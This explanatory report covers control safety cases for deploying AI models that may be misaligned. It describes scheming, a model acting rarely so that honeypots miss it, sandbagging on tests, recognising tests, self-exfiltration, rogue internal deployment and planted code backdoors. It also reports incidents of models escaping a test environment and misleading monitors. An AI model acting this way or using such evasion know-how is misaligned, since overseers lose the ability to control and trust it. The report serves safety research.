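# Control-based safety cases for deploying possibly misaligned AI models

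## What a control safety case claims and when a developer needs one

A control safety case is a structured argument that monitoring and containment keep the risk of deploying an AI model acceptable, even if the model is working against the developer. Researchers adapted the idea of a safety case from industries such as nuclear power, where operators have long had to argue in writing that a plant is safe enough to run. A developer can make this argument without trusting the model's intentions, which matters when nobody yet knows how to verify them.

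### Safety cases and their parts

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. For AI they are still more of an ambition than a practice, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star".

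*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular thing, such as that a model cannot copy itself out of a company's servers. Evidence is whatever establishes facts bearing on the claim, such as the results of tests in which the model tried to get out and failed. The argument is the rule that connects the evidence to the claim, and it is easy to leave out. Failed attempts in a test show that the model cannot escape only if the test was no harder than escaping the real servers and the model was doing its best, and someone has to explain why both hold. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published safety case on hacking ability for attaching evidence directly to a claim, with no argument.

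Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add the objectives (the level of safety the developer sets out to show) and the scope (the conditions under which the argument holds). They also put the burden of proof on the developer, so the system counts as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe. A record of good practice, such as a list of every test the developer ran, does not meet that burden because it does not explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

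In older industries, much of the evidence comes from design, because engineers specify each part and know how it fails. Developers don't specify a large AI model's abilities this way. As Lee and colleagues point out, they discover them by testing the model after training. Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have relied too heavily on such testing. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that tests before release are only one step among many. Their objection is reasonable for any AI system. The risk that a control safety case addresses adds a further difficulty, because the model being tested may have a reason to pass.

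### Scheming, and why tests cannot rule it out

A model is scheming when it covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend while appearing to cooperate. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) describe a scheming model as one that is misaligned (its goals differ from those its developer intended), hides its misalignment from the people overseeing it, and plans several steps ahead. They include goals the model picks up while working as well as goals it acquired in training. A model that misbehaves openly may also be misaligned, but its developer can see the fault and correct it.

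One would expect both a well-aligned model and a scheming model that wants its developer to deploy it to behave well in a test. Testers try to tell the two apart with honeypots, which are staged opportunities to do something forbidden, such as switching off oversight. Balesni and colleagues explain that a scheming model might still pass because it recognises the honeypot as a test, or because it thinks the opportunity is real but not worth the risk of getting caught. It might also act on good opportunities only rarely, say once in 10,000.

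That rare-failure strategy is hard to detect with honeypots. Suppose a developer stages 1,000 honeypots to test a model that acts on one opportunity in 10,000. The model has about a 90% chance of passing every test, yet it would act about a hundred times over a million comparable opportunities in deployment. More realistic honeypots don't help, because the strategy works even if the model can't tell tests from reality.

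Reading the model's reasoning for signs of pretence would help if the written reasoning reflects what the model is really doing, but there is some reason to doubt that it does. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models*, some of those sources described internal models that concealed how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. These are insiders' accounts in the press, not published measurements, so they should carry little weight.

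### Four kinds of argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sorted the arguments a developer might make into four kinds. They motivated the scheme by asking how one might establish that a robber will not steal a diamond. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, have since built on the scheme, including in a sketch of a control safety case.

Four kinds of argument can support the claim that a model is safe, and each resembles a reason to believe that a diamond is safe from a robber. An inability argument claims that the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome even with no restrictions, running on an unwatched server with plenty of computing power, just as an infant who cannot walk could not steal the diamond. A control argument claims that the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome given the restrictions placed on it, even if it tries,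 like a robber who could steal the diamond if free but is in jail. A trustworthiness argument claims that the model would not cause the outcome even if it could, like a robber who is free and able to steal but does not. In a deference argument, people accept an AI adviser's verdict on another system because they have good reason to think its judgement is at least as reliable as their own, as they might accept an assurance from the head of the security service that the diamond is safe.

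The jail stands for control measures, which are anything outside the model's own dispositions that restricts or checks it, such as monitoring, isolation from the internet or limited permissions. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is not a control measure, because its effect depends on the model's dispositions.

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on the four kinds of argument roughly in that order as models improve. Developers would rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness, and on deference once AI systems and their surroundings become too complex for people to assess unaided. Their ratings of the arguments partly explain this order. Tests of dangerous abilities need no new science and can be very convincing, but they stop supporting a safety case early, because a model that could automate half of all cognitive work, by economic value,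 would probably have some of the abilities they test for, such as running copies of itself on the internet at a profit. Control measures need engineering more than fundamental research, and Clymer and colleagues thought they could cover models of that strength, though perhaps not models that can devise evasion plans no human tester would consider. Trustworthiness arguments for advanced models probably need fundamental research advances. Deference to an AI adviser first requires an argument that the adviser is trustworthy.

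This forecast was about which arguments would get the most emphasis. A single safety case can combine several of them, and a control safety case nearly always does.

### The premises of the control argument

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. The developer has secured the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), so that nobody can run a copy without the restrictions.
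2. Control measures restrict what the model and its users can do.
3. The untrusted parts of the system pursue their best available strategy for bringing about the unacceptable outcome.
4. Under the restrictions, even that strategy fails.

If all four hold, the outcome will not occur during the period the case covers, or in practice its probability will be no higher than a small stated limit. Most of the work is showing that the best strategy fails. A red team, the people and systems that play the adversary in a test, looks for strategies and checks whether the model could carry them out against the measures in place.

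The developer has to decide which parts of the system to treat as untrusted. Clymer and colleagues give the example of an agent whose work is checked by a second model, a watchdog. The developer might treat the agent and its user as untrusted and the watchdog as reliable. The control argument doesn't show that the watchdog is reliable, so the developer must support that with a separate trustworthiness argument, and if that argument is weak, so is the safety case. With control, the developer therefore still has to justify some trust, but less of it, and in a component that may be simpler to judge.

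A developer who makes a control argument assumes that the model pursues its best strategy, but only for the sake of argument. The developer is not reporting that the model is misaligned, just as a bank that requires two signatures on a large transfer is not accusing its clerks of theft. In Balesni and colleagues' worked example, the agent counts as untrusted because it is capable enough that scheming is hard to rule out, not because anyone has caught it misbehaving.

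Why the assumption is cautious is easiest to see in the way they break down the risk:

P(scheming leads to the outcome) = P(the model can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(the outcome follows, if it schemes)

A trustworthiness argument tries to make the middle factor small. A control argument sets the first two factors to 1 and works only on the last. Suppose the control measures hold the last factor to 1 in 1,000. Then the total cannot exceed 1 in 1,000, whether the model is certain to scheme or has a 1% chance of doing so. A developer who claimed credit for the 1% could report a risk of 1 in 100,000, but most of that improvement would rest on a figure that nobody knows how to measure. (Balesni and colleagues warn that any numbers put into this formula today would probably be poorly calibrated; they offer it as a way to organise the reasoning.)

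Assuming the worst about the model's intentions also covers models that are not scheming. If no strategy available to the model can cause the outcome, a confused or careless model under the same restrictions cannot cause it either, because a hostile model could have chosen the same actions. But this assumption is pessimistic only about what the model wants. It does not allow for misjudging what the model can do, or for strategies the red team missed, and either error carries over into the conclusion.

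### One coding agent, four arguments

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a decision at an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that share a workspace with people. The company wants an AI coding agent to write product code. One outcome to prevent is a hidden flaw in that code that lets a robot injure someone.

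To make an inability argument, RobotCorp would have to show that the agent could not write such a flaw and get it into a robot even if nobody reviewed its work and it could merge changes freely. That looks hopeless, because an agent good enough to write the control software is very likely good enough to write it badly on purpose.

With a trustworthiness argument, RobotCorp would concede that the agent has the ability and opportunity to cause harm, and would have to show that the agent would never use them. Beyond clean review results, the company would need reason to believe that the agent behaves the same way when it has worked out that no one is watching, and in situations unlike any the testers tried. With a deference argument, the company would instead rely on an AI adviser that had assessed the agent and judged it safe. It would then have to establish the adviser's own trustworthiness,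 by showing that the adviser judges safety at least as well as human assessors and reports its judgements honestly.

For control, the company has to show that a flaw planted by the agent would not injure anyone, whatever the agent's intentions. This means showing that checks on the generated code would find the flaw, that the robots would tolerate faulty code the checks missed, that general IT security would stop the agent from reaching other systems, and that staff could shut down the affected systems in time. Most of these claims are about RobotCorp and its products, which it can inspect and change. They are still hard to establish, and Barrett and colleagues had not gathered the evidence for their new controls when they published.

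### When the argument is needed

A developer needs a control argument when its model is too capable for an inability argument and the evidence of the model's alignment is too weak to rely on. An old, weak model such as GPT-2 does not need one. Balesni and colleagues illustrate the need with a hypothetical agent that prepares training data for other models inside an AI company. The agent does well on tests of the reasoning that scheming requires, so the company cannot argue that it is unable to scheme. When testers instruct it to tamper with the data in a simulation, it succeeds about half the time, so the company cannot argue that it is unable to do harm. The company therefore relies on control, with evidence of alignment as extra support. The agent is used only inside the company, but this still counts as deployment, and some of the worst outcomes, such as sabotage of safety research, could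 happen before any public release.

Balesni and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers relied mainly on inability arguments, and that no safety case could rest primarily on alignment. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues wrote that inability arguments will probably no longer work for the most capable systems. They pointed to the incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They still knew of no published case that rests on a model's alignment and that a customer could reuse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, lists alignment alongside sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring, which is consistent with the company not considering alignment sufficient by itself.

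A safety case presented as an inability argument can depend on control. RobotCorp's team began with a published case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model was unable to cause severe harm by scheming. The claim covered only use inside Google and assumed the company's own oversight, so Barrett and colleagues argue that it was really a control case. Customers who buy access to the model do not get that oversight. The harm threshold did not fit either, because reviewers read "severe" as more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. The team ended up drafting its own control case, and the chief executive now had to decide whether to pay for developing the controls and gathering the evidence, rather than whether to deploy the agent.

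## Stating the deployment, the outcomes to prevent and the risk allowed

Before a developer can show that a model's best strategy fails, it must state where the model will run, which outcomes it must prevent and the highest chance of them it will accept. Clymer and colleagues put this at the start of a six-step procedure modelled on failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers examine how each part of a machine could fail.

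1. Define the whole system and the deployment decision.
2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes.
3. Justify the assumptions about the setting.
4. Divide the system into subsystems.
5. Assess the risk that a subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Assess the risk that several subsystems cause one together.

### The system and the decision

This example and its figures are invented. A company wants its engineers to use an AI coding agent on its internal software for 90 days. It expects them to run 1,000,000 sessions, each covering one task from the engineer's request to the agent's last action. The one unacceptable outcome is a harmful change to security-critical code that stays in production long enough to do damage. Security-critical code handles things like passwords and access rights, and production is the software the company runs. The company will accept at most a 0.1% chance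 of this outcome over the 90 days.

Clymer and colleagues define the system to include ordinary software, people and procedures as well as AI models. Their example is OpenAI's millions of copies of GPT-4, the contractors who review flagged outputs and the rules for changing the scope of the deployment. In the worked example, the company has to describe the agent and its permissions, a second model that monitors the sessions, the engineers who review code, and the procedure for shutting the agent down. If the description leaves out how a change reaches production, nobody can check whether the agent could skip the review.

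The deployment decision has to be just as specific. A case for 90 days of internal use does not support selling the agent to customers or running it for a second 90 days. Clymer and colleagues would require a reassessment before any extension, much as operators in other industries must renew their certificates.

A safety case can easily overlook internal use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. A safety case may also need to cover testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. A safety case that applied only from the model's release would not have covered this incident.

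The boundary around an AI system is also harder to draw than the boundary around an aircraft. Lee and colleagues point out that an AI system's risks change with fine-tuning, added software and context, and that a company using another firm's model may not control when the model changes. The company in the example should therefore name the exact version of the agent and the tools it may use. A real company would probably find complications that the example lacks. According to a summary of Bowman's (2025) talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, work on a real deployment exposed critical constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

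### From "no catastrophe" to a list of outcomes

Nobody can test the claim that a system "won't cause a catastrophe", so Clymer and colleagues break it down into claims about what the system will do, such as that the model's weights will stay on the company's servers. They attribute a catastrophe to the AI systems only if it would have been unlikely without the systems' direct involvement. By the same rule, the worked example excludes flaws that an engineer plants without the agent's help.

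Anthropic (2025) drew up a list of this kind for Claude Opus 4 in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. The report defines sabotage as misaligned actions that a model takes autonomously and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It sets out nine pathways, and for each one Anthropic estimated how often the model would have to misbehave (frequency) and how difficult the hardest single action would be (complexity).

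| Pathway | What the model would do | Frequency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse sandbagging on safety research | Do deliberately poor work across many safety tasks | High | Low |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Tamper with a few important experiments or plant costly bugs | Low | High |
| Code backdoors | Leave security holes that later models can find more easily than people can | Low | High |
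| Poisoned training data | Corrupt the data that shapes its successors' goals | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaks | Put the developer's confidential information on the internet | Low | Low |
| Self-exfiltration | Copy model weights to an outside server and keep itself running there | Low | High |
| Rogue internal deployment | Run an unmonitored copy of itself on the developer's own systems | Moderate | High |
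| Sabotage at other AI developers | Do similar damage where another developer uses the model for research | Varied | Varied |
| Decision sabotage in governments | Slant the information that reaches officials | High | Moderate |

None of these is a catastrophe in itself. Anthropic chose intermediate outcomes because it expects the overwhelming majority of the risk in scope to pass through one of them or something similar that the same safeguards address. A developer can look for a backdoor and remove it, but can do little about the catastrophe that the backdoor might later make possible.

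The drawback of using intermediate outcomes is that each one depends on a disputable theory of how it leads to harm. For example, leaks are on the list because Anthropic assumes that its own effectiveness as a company reduces the risk from AI. A reviewer who doubted that might still worry about leaks, but for different reasons and perhaps less.

The estimates of frequency and complexity show where control will be difficult. A model that has to slant thousands of briefings gives a monitor thousands of chances to notice, whereas a leak might take one easy action. The outcome in the worked example resembles the code backdoors pathway, in which the model needs to succeed only rarely, so the company cannot count on seeing a pattern before the harm occurs.

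### What a missing pathway costs

If the list omits a pathway, no red team tests it and no estimate includes it. Suppose a developer shows that each of nine pathways has at most a 0.01% chance of occurring, for a total of at most 0.09%, which is within a limit of 0.1%. If an unlisted tenth pathway has a 1% chance, the true risk is at least ten times the limit, but the developer still reports 0.09%. Better tests of the nine would not reveal the mistake. Clymer and colleagues cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned that safety arguments often omit important threats and that evaluators may not notice the gap.

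Anthropic does not claim that its list of nine pathways is complete, and says that the space of such risks is not deeply understood. It does claim that its evidence on the nine would also largely address any other sabotage pathway that poses a severe risk. METR, an outside reviewer, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that low risk on all nine pathways indicates low sabotage risk overall. Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6 has eight numbered pathways.

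This defence works best for evidence about the model in general. If a model cannot reliably hide complicated plans, that also reduces the risk from complicated plans nobody has listed. Control measures tend to be more specific. For example, a monitor that reads code changes does not protect against a leak by email. A complete list therefore matters more when a developer relies more on control.

Developers also need a rule for what goes on the list. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI fully tracks a capability only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, newly possible because of advanced AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Requiring that a risk be measurable makes sense for a testing programme, but a risk can be just as large when nobody can measure it yet. OpenAI put sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards in a second group for further research, although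 both directly affect whether control works. For models that reach its higher capability levels, it does require that the case for their safeguards hold up against any ability or tendency to undermine them that testers find.

### Assumptions about the setting, and secured weights

In the third step, the developer justifies the claims that do not depend on how the AI behaves. One example from Clymer and colleagues is that companies with permission to fine-tune a model will follow the terms of service. Anthropic's report relies on the assumption that no major government uses a Claude model in a way that would let the model heavily influence high-stakes decisions. The company in the worked example assumes that its engineers are not trying to sabotage it and that its list of security-critical files is complete. The list is worth checking, because a harmful change to an unlisted file might still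 give an attacker access to the password system.

Every control argument has as its first premise that the model's weights are secure, which is partly an assumption of this kind. If someone steals the weights, the evidence about the control measures does not apply to the stolen copy, and the developer cannot withdraw that copy if the model proves more dangerous than expected. For the same reasons, a control argument cannot cover copies of a model whose weights the developer has published.

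Clymer and colleagues place theft by outsiders who have no meaningful help from the AI in the third step. Independent auditors can provide evidence for this step by trying to break in. Theft involving the model depends on the model's behaviour, so it belongs in the fifth and sixth steps.

Anthropic says it protects its model weights by strictly limiting how much data can leave its data centres, which makes such large files hard to copy out, and by requiring two parties to approve access. It calls these measures fairly strong assurances against agents that are less capable than human experts or that know little about its systems. The measures might not hold against a stronger model, so a developer would need to recheck this claim before applying it to a successor.

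In a rogue internal deployment, the model runs on the developer's own servers without its usual safeguards. Keeping the weights on those servers doesn't prevent this, so the company in the worked example has to control who can start a copy of the agent as well as who can download one.

### Choosing which components to trust

A developer can rarely be certain which components it can rely on. Clymer and colleagues suggest going through the possible combinations of reliable and unreliable models, estimating how likely each is, and asking what the unreliable models could do in each.

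The company in the worked example treats every copy of the agent as untrusted but wants to trust the monitor. Suppose it is 99% sure that the monitor is reliable, and that an unreliable monitor would let the agent do anything. The 1% chance of an unreliable monitor then puts the risk at ten times the limit, even if a reliable monitor never misses anything. The company needs either much better evidence about the monitor or another check, such as human review, that still works when the monitor fails.

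A company can get better evidence about its monitor's intentions by using a weaker model as the monitor. Clymer and colleagues describe an argument that a model cannot be faking good behaviour because it lacks the abilities this requires, such as knowing enough about its own situation to see a reason to hide its goals. This argument is easier to make for a weak model, but a weak model is also less skilled as a monitor and more likely to miss a subtle flaw.

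The company trusts its engineers not to cause harm deliberately, but it assumes that they get tired and make mistakes, and that the agent may try to mislead them. Anthropic similarly excluded from its pilot report any harm in which people's deliberate actions play a central role. A developer that sells access to strangers would usually have to treat its users, as well as the agent, as adversaries.

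### Subsystems and what they can do together

A deployment can involve millions of running copies, which is too many to analyse at once. Clymer and colleagues therefore divide it into subsystems, such as one agent together with the models that monitor it. In the worked example, a subsystem is one session, which consists of a copy of the agent, its permissions and the monitor that examines its work. The fifth step is to check whether any one session could get a harmful change into production without meaningful help from another.

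If the company catches the agent planting a flaw, it can suspend the agent before the next attempt. The million sessions are therefore not independent, and the final estimate of risk has to account for the company's response.

The sixth step deals with harm that no session could cause alone. One session might add a function that looks harmless, and a later session might call it in a way that disables a password check. A reviewer who saw each change separately could reasonably approve both. The first session could leave a note for the second in the code, so they would not need a private channel.

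Clymer and colleagues describe larger versions of this problem. Many copies might attack at once, leaving the developer no time to learn from the first failure. Copies that run hospitals or power grids might threaten to stop work, and thousands might pool their abilities to do something that one copy could not. Training a thousand copies to cooperate in a mock attack is impractical, so the researchers suggest indirect evidence. A developer can estimate how many illicit messages could pass between copies before someone notices. It can also measure how much better the copies get at a dangerous task as their number grows from 10 to 100 to 1,000, but the researchers warn that the copies might deliberately underperform in such a test.

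### How much risk to allow

A risk limit needs a severity and a probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines it as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This definition does not include a probability, and OpenAI asks for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, so the wording may change. Clymer and colleagues give a probability of 0.1% for a deployment window, but only as an illustration.

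A developer's risk limit can be compared with those in other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. If a developer accepted a 0.1% risk in each 90-day window, the risk would be about 0.4% a year, or forty times the level at which the nuclear risk becomes unacceptable. That seems much too high for an event that kills thousands.

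Clymer and colleagues recommend stricter limits for worse outcomes. They cite a risk matrix from the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sorts risks into five levels of severity and five of likelihood. Under the matrix, a more severe outcome must be less likely for the risk to be acceptable. On the same principle, a developer should accept a far smaller chance of humanity losing control of its future than of an accident that kills 10 to 100 people.

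This is why 0.1% is easier to defend in the worked example. A harmful change in production would lead to a catastrophe only if other things also went wrong. If one such change in a hundred led to a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 100,000 per window, but the one in a hundred is a guess. Koessler and colleagues note that intermediate events are usually easier to estimate than final harms, but that the right limit for them is harder to set.

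Many industries also require more than keeping risk under a limit. In British practice, operators whose risk falls between an upper and a lower threshold must make it "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding protections until the cost of another would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Under that rule, the company could not stop at a risk of 0.1% if a cheap extra check would halve it.

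All these limits can be criticized as arbitrary, since no evidence supports choosing 0.1% over 0.2%. Lee and colleagues add that acceptable limits are hard to define because the AI harms under discussion have not happened yet, so people mostly have to infer how severe they would be. The estimates that a developer compares with the limit are also unreliable.

Koessler and colleagues reply that a company accepts some level of risk whenever it deploys a model, whether or not it writes the level down. Writing it down in advance makes it harder to decide, after seeing the final estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. They concede that a fixed limit also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Partly for that reason, they want risk limits to inform decisions without determining them, and they consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to set them. This is a good argument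 for having a limit, but it leaves open where the limit should be, which depends on how people weigh harms against benefits and how cautious they want to be when the estimates are poor.

In practice, developers mostly avoid the question. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), they usually set capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards once a model can do certain things. Koessler and colleagues themselves recommended relying mainly on these for now, because capabilities are easier to measure than risk. A developer can use a capability threshold to decide when it needs a control argument, but not to judge whether the argument is good enough. That depends on how much risk remains under the restrictions once the model has crossed the threshold.

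Some developers instead measure marginal risk, the difference a model makes relative to a baseline. Unlike an absolute limit, this requires choosing a baseline, and developers choose different ones. The company in the worked example could compare its agent with human programmers, who also sometimes plant flaws, but the agent might look better or worse depending on which programmers the company chose.

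A 0.1% risk spread evenly over a million sessions is one in a billion per session, which happens to match the aviation figure per flight-hour. To confirm a rate that low by counting failures, the company would need about three billion test sessions in a row without one, and a scheming agent could still behave well in all of them. So the company has to argue from what the agent can do and how well the control measures work against it.

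## Showing that the red team is as strong as the model

Suppose a red team attacks the safeguards in the worked example 500 times, and the safeguards stop every attempt. To make a control argument, the company has to show that even the agent's best strategy would fail. It therefore also has to show that the agent could not have found a strategy much better than the ones the red team tried.

Balesni and colleagues want the red team to be more capable than the model at getting around the control measures, but they know of no reliable way to demonstrate that it is. Clymer and colleagues accept that any red team will miss some strategies, so they ask only that it be "sufficiently competitive" with the model and its users. This second standard is more realistic, but a company that adopts it has to allow for the model being somewhat better than the red team, for example by showing that the safeguards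 held by a clear margin.

The comparison is also worth little unless the tests resemble the real danger and the model did its best in them.

### Tests that stand for the real outcome

Letting an agent try to sabotage production would be an unsafe way to test whether it can, so the red team uses a proxy task. This is a safe task chosen so that failing it implies that the model can't do the dangerous task. The proxy task must therefore be one that any model capable of the dangerous task could also do.

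Some proxy tasks meet this condition better than others. To test whether a model could break into a laboratory's servers, Clymer and colleagues suggest giving it the relevant information and asking it to recognise weaknesses in a login system. A model that fails with this help would probably fail without it too. To test whether a model could support itself on the internet, they suggest asking it to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Failing this task would show less, because the model might earn money some other way.

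In the worked example, the proxy task could be to get a harmless, marked change past the monitor and the reviewers in a copy of the company's software. The reviewers must not know when a test is under way, because they would then read more carefully than usual and make the test harder than a real attack.

The red team also has to know what the real outcome would require. METR criticized Anthropic's pilot report for rating how complex a model's actions would have to be to sabotage safety research or poison training data without explaining how it arrived at the ratings. METR thought that current systems might conceivably manage such sabotage if a developer took no precautions. Without a description of the steps, a reviewer can't tell whether a proxy task is easier or harder than causing the real outcome.

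METR also thought the report focused too much on how well a model carries out research tasks and too little on how it might influence the direction of the research. A model could fail every proxy task that tests how well it carries out research and still be able to influence the research's direction. Balesni and colleagues add that some abilities may appear only when a model interacts with millions of people and other AI systems, conditions that no test can fully reproduce.

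### Bringing out the model's full ability

A model may fail a proxy task because it lacks the ability, because nobody prompted it well, or because it is holding back. Only a lack of ability supports the safety case. To rule out the other two explanations, testers use elicitation, which means trying to bring out the model's full ability.

According to Clymer and colleagues, the standard method in 2024 was for the red team to do the task itself and then fine-tune the model on recordings of that work. If the model still fails after this training, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task. Failure after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success, is weaker evidence, because the training can't reinforce the right approach if the model never tries it.

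Fine-tuning on demonstrations can fail too. The demonstrations may be too few or too similar, the training may go wrong, and a sufficiently advanced model might resist it. The model may also be better at an approach that the demonstrators did not use. Balesni and colleagues give the example of a model that solves hard physics problems best by writing simulations. If the testers train it only on exact mathematical solutions, it will use simulations less often and look weaker than it is.

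They also require demonstrations from someone at least as capable as the model. This is a problem in the worked example, because the agent may write better code than the red team. Long tasks add another difficulty, because after several steps the agent is working in a situation its own choices created, which no longer matches the demonstrations. A model that detected the difference might go back to underperforming.

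In its 2024 sketches of possible safety cases, Anthropic suggested that testers read the transcripts of failed tasks to check that the model really tried, and fine-tune the model on the test itself wherever possible. It also suggested running the test on models of several sizes, because a sudden drop in performance at a larger size could be a sign of sandbagging.

Anthropic's elicitation for Claude Opus 4 was more modest. In its pilot report, Anthropic used three tests of whether the model could carry out sabotage without getting caught. In one, SHADE-Arena, the model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task, and has to complete the side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic made a "moderate effort" to elicit good performance, including small-scale fine-tuning that did not work. When Opus 4 could reason at length before acting, it was completely unable to avoid mentioning the side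 task. In another test, Anthropic used the standard prompts and no further elicitation.

Anthropic took the poor results as evidence that Opus 4 cannot reliably hide complex sabotage. But it was not highly confident in its elicitation on any of the three tests, and said that better prompting could plausibly improve performance noticeably. Light fine-tuning on similar tasks had made no practical difference to slightly earlier models, which is some evidence against that possibility.

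This is a serious caveat for anyone who wants to reuse the evidence in a control argument. Anthropic could also cite evidence about the model's goals, but a developer that assumes the worst about those goals can't, so it has less other evidence to rely on if its tests underestimated the model. METR gave an example of what cheap elicitation might miss. Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes. METR thought the model might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive setup, such as one that takes a vote among 1,000 attempts. It did not think this made Opus 4 dangerous, partly because the setup would be impractical.

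### When the model holds back

Sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, is harder to deal with than poor prompting because the model is working against the testers. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether testers would notice it. One team trained two models to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave three others harmless quirks that might arouse suspicion. A second team had to work out which of the five models were underperforming.

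After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity, the second team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging. It then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, and it classified two of the five correctly.

However, training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It sometimes improved the models that weren't sandbagging too, so the team still had trouble telling them apart. A control argument doesn't require that distinction, because the company needs to know how capable the agent is at its best, and it can use the score after training whether or not the agent was holding back before.

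This remedy worked only when the demonstration came from the same kind of test. Training on tasks where the models were not underperforming did not help. A red team can't demonstrate an attack that only the agent knows. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with a password may be easier to restore than one that holds back for its own reasons. They add that ten models and a single team of testers are too few for any statistical guarantee.

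Balesni and colleagues describe two other ways to argue that a model is not sandbagging. A developer can monitor the model's reasoning during the test for signs that it intends to underperform, provided the model can't disguise that reasoning. The developer can also argue that the model lacks the abilities that sandbagging requires. The second argument is circular if those are the abilities under test, since a sandbagging model would appear to lack them.

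Anthropic argued that Opus 4 would have gained little by pretending to be unreliable, because Anthropic would then use it less and give it less access. METR countered that a misaligned model might want to hide its abilities while it waited for a better opportunity. METR's position is stronger for a control argument, which assumes that the model pursues its best strategy. A model could also do excellent work on ordinary tasks and underperform only on tests of sabotage. It would then keep its access and might face weaker safeguards.

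Anthropic's stronger point was that its models had improved gradually. If Opus 4 was faking its unreliability, models would have had to go quickly from unreliable to reliable and able to hide it. This is good evidence as long as each model resembles the last, but it would be weaker after a large change in how the developer trains its models.

### Models that recognise a test

To sandbag only in tests, a model has to recognise them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors,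 so red teams should expect the problem to grow.

Models mention their suspicions much less often than one might expect from these scores. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) examined the written reasoning of 15 models and found that, in 11 of them, signs that the model took the task for a test appeared less than 5% of the time in every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports an extremely low rate. But Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such suspicions 20% of the time early in training and 80% of the time later.

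These results are compatible, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. How often a model says it suspects a test is therefore only a lower limit on how often it recognises one, and a red team can't treat a low rate as evidence that its tests look real.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarizes the conflicting evidence. In one study, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of openly available reasoning models. A model that recognises a test may behave better, but Li and colleagues point out that it might also behave worse, because it has realised that nothing it does there has consequences. Overestimating the agent for this reason will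 only make the red team too cautious, but underestimating it may lead the red team to approve safeguards that are too weak.

According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test. METR suggests directly measuring how well a model can tell tests from deployment, preferably after fine-tuning it to do so. If the model still can't tell them apart, it will have difficulty underperforming only in tests.

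### Is the red team competitive?

Clymer and colleagues give three reasons to think a red team can match a moderately capable model. The red team has information about the safeguards that the model lacks, it can try again after a failure, and it can use AI assistance. All three reasons depend on details of the deployment, so the company has to check that each one holds.

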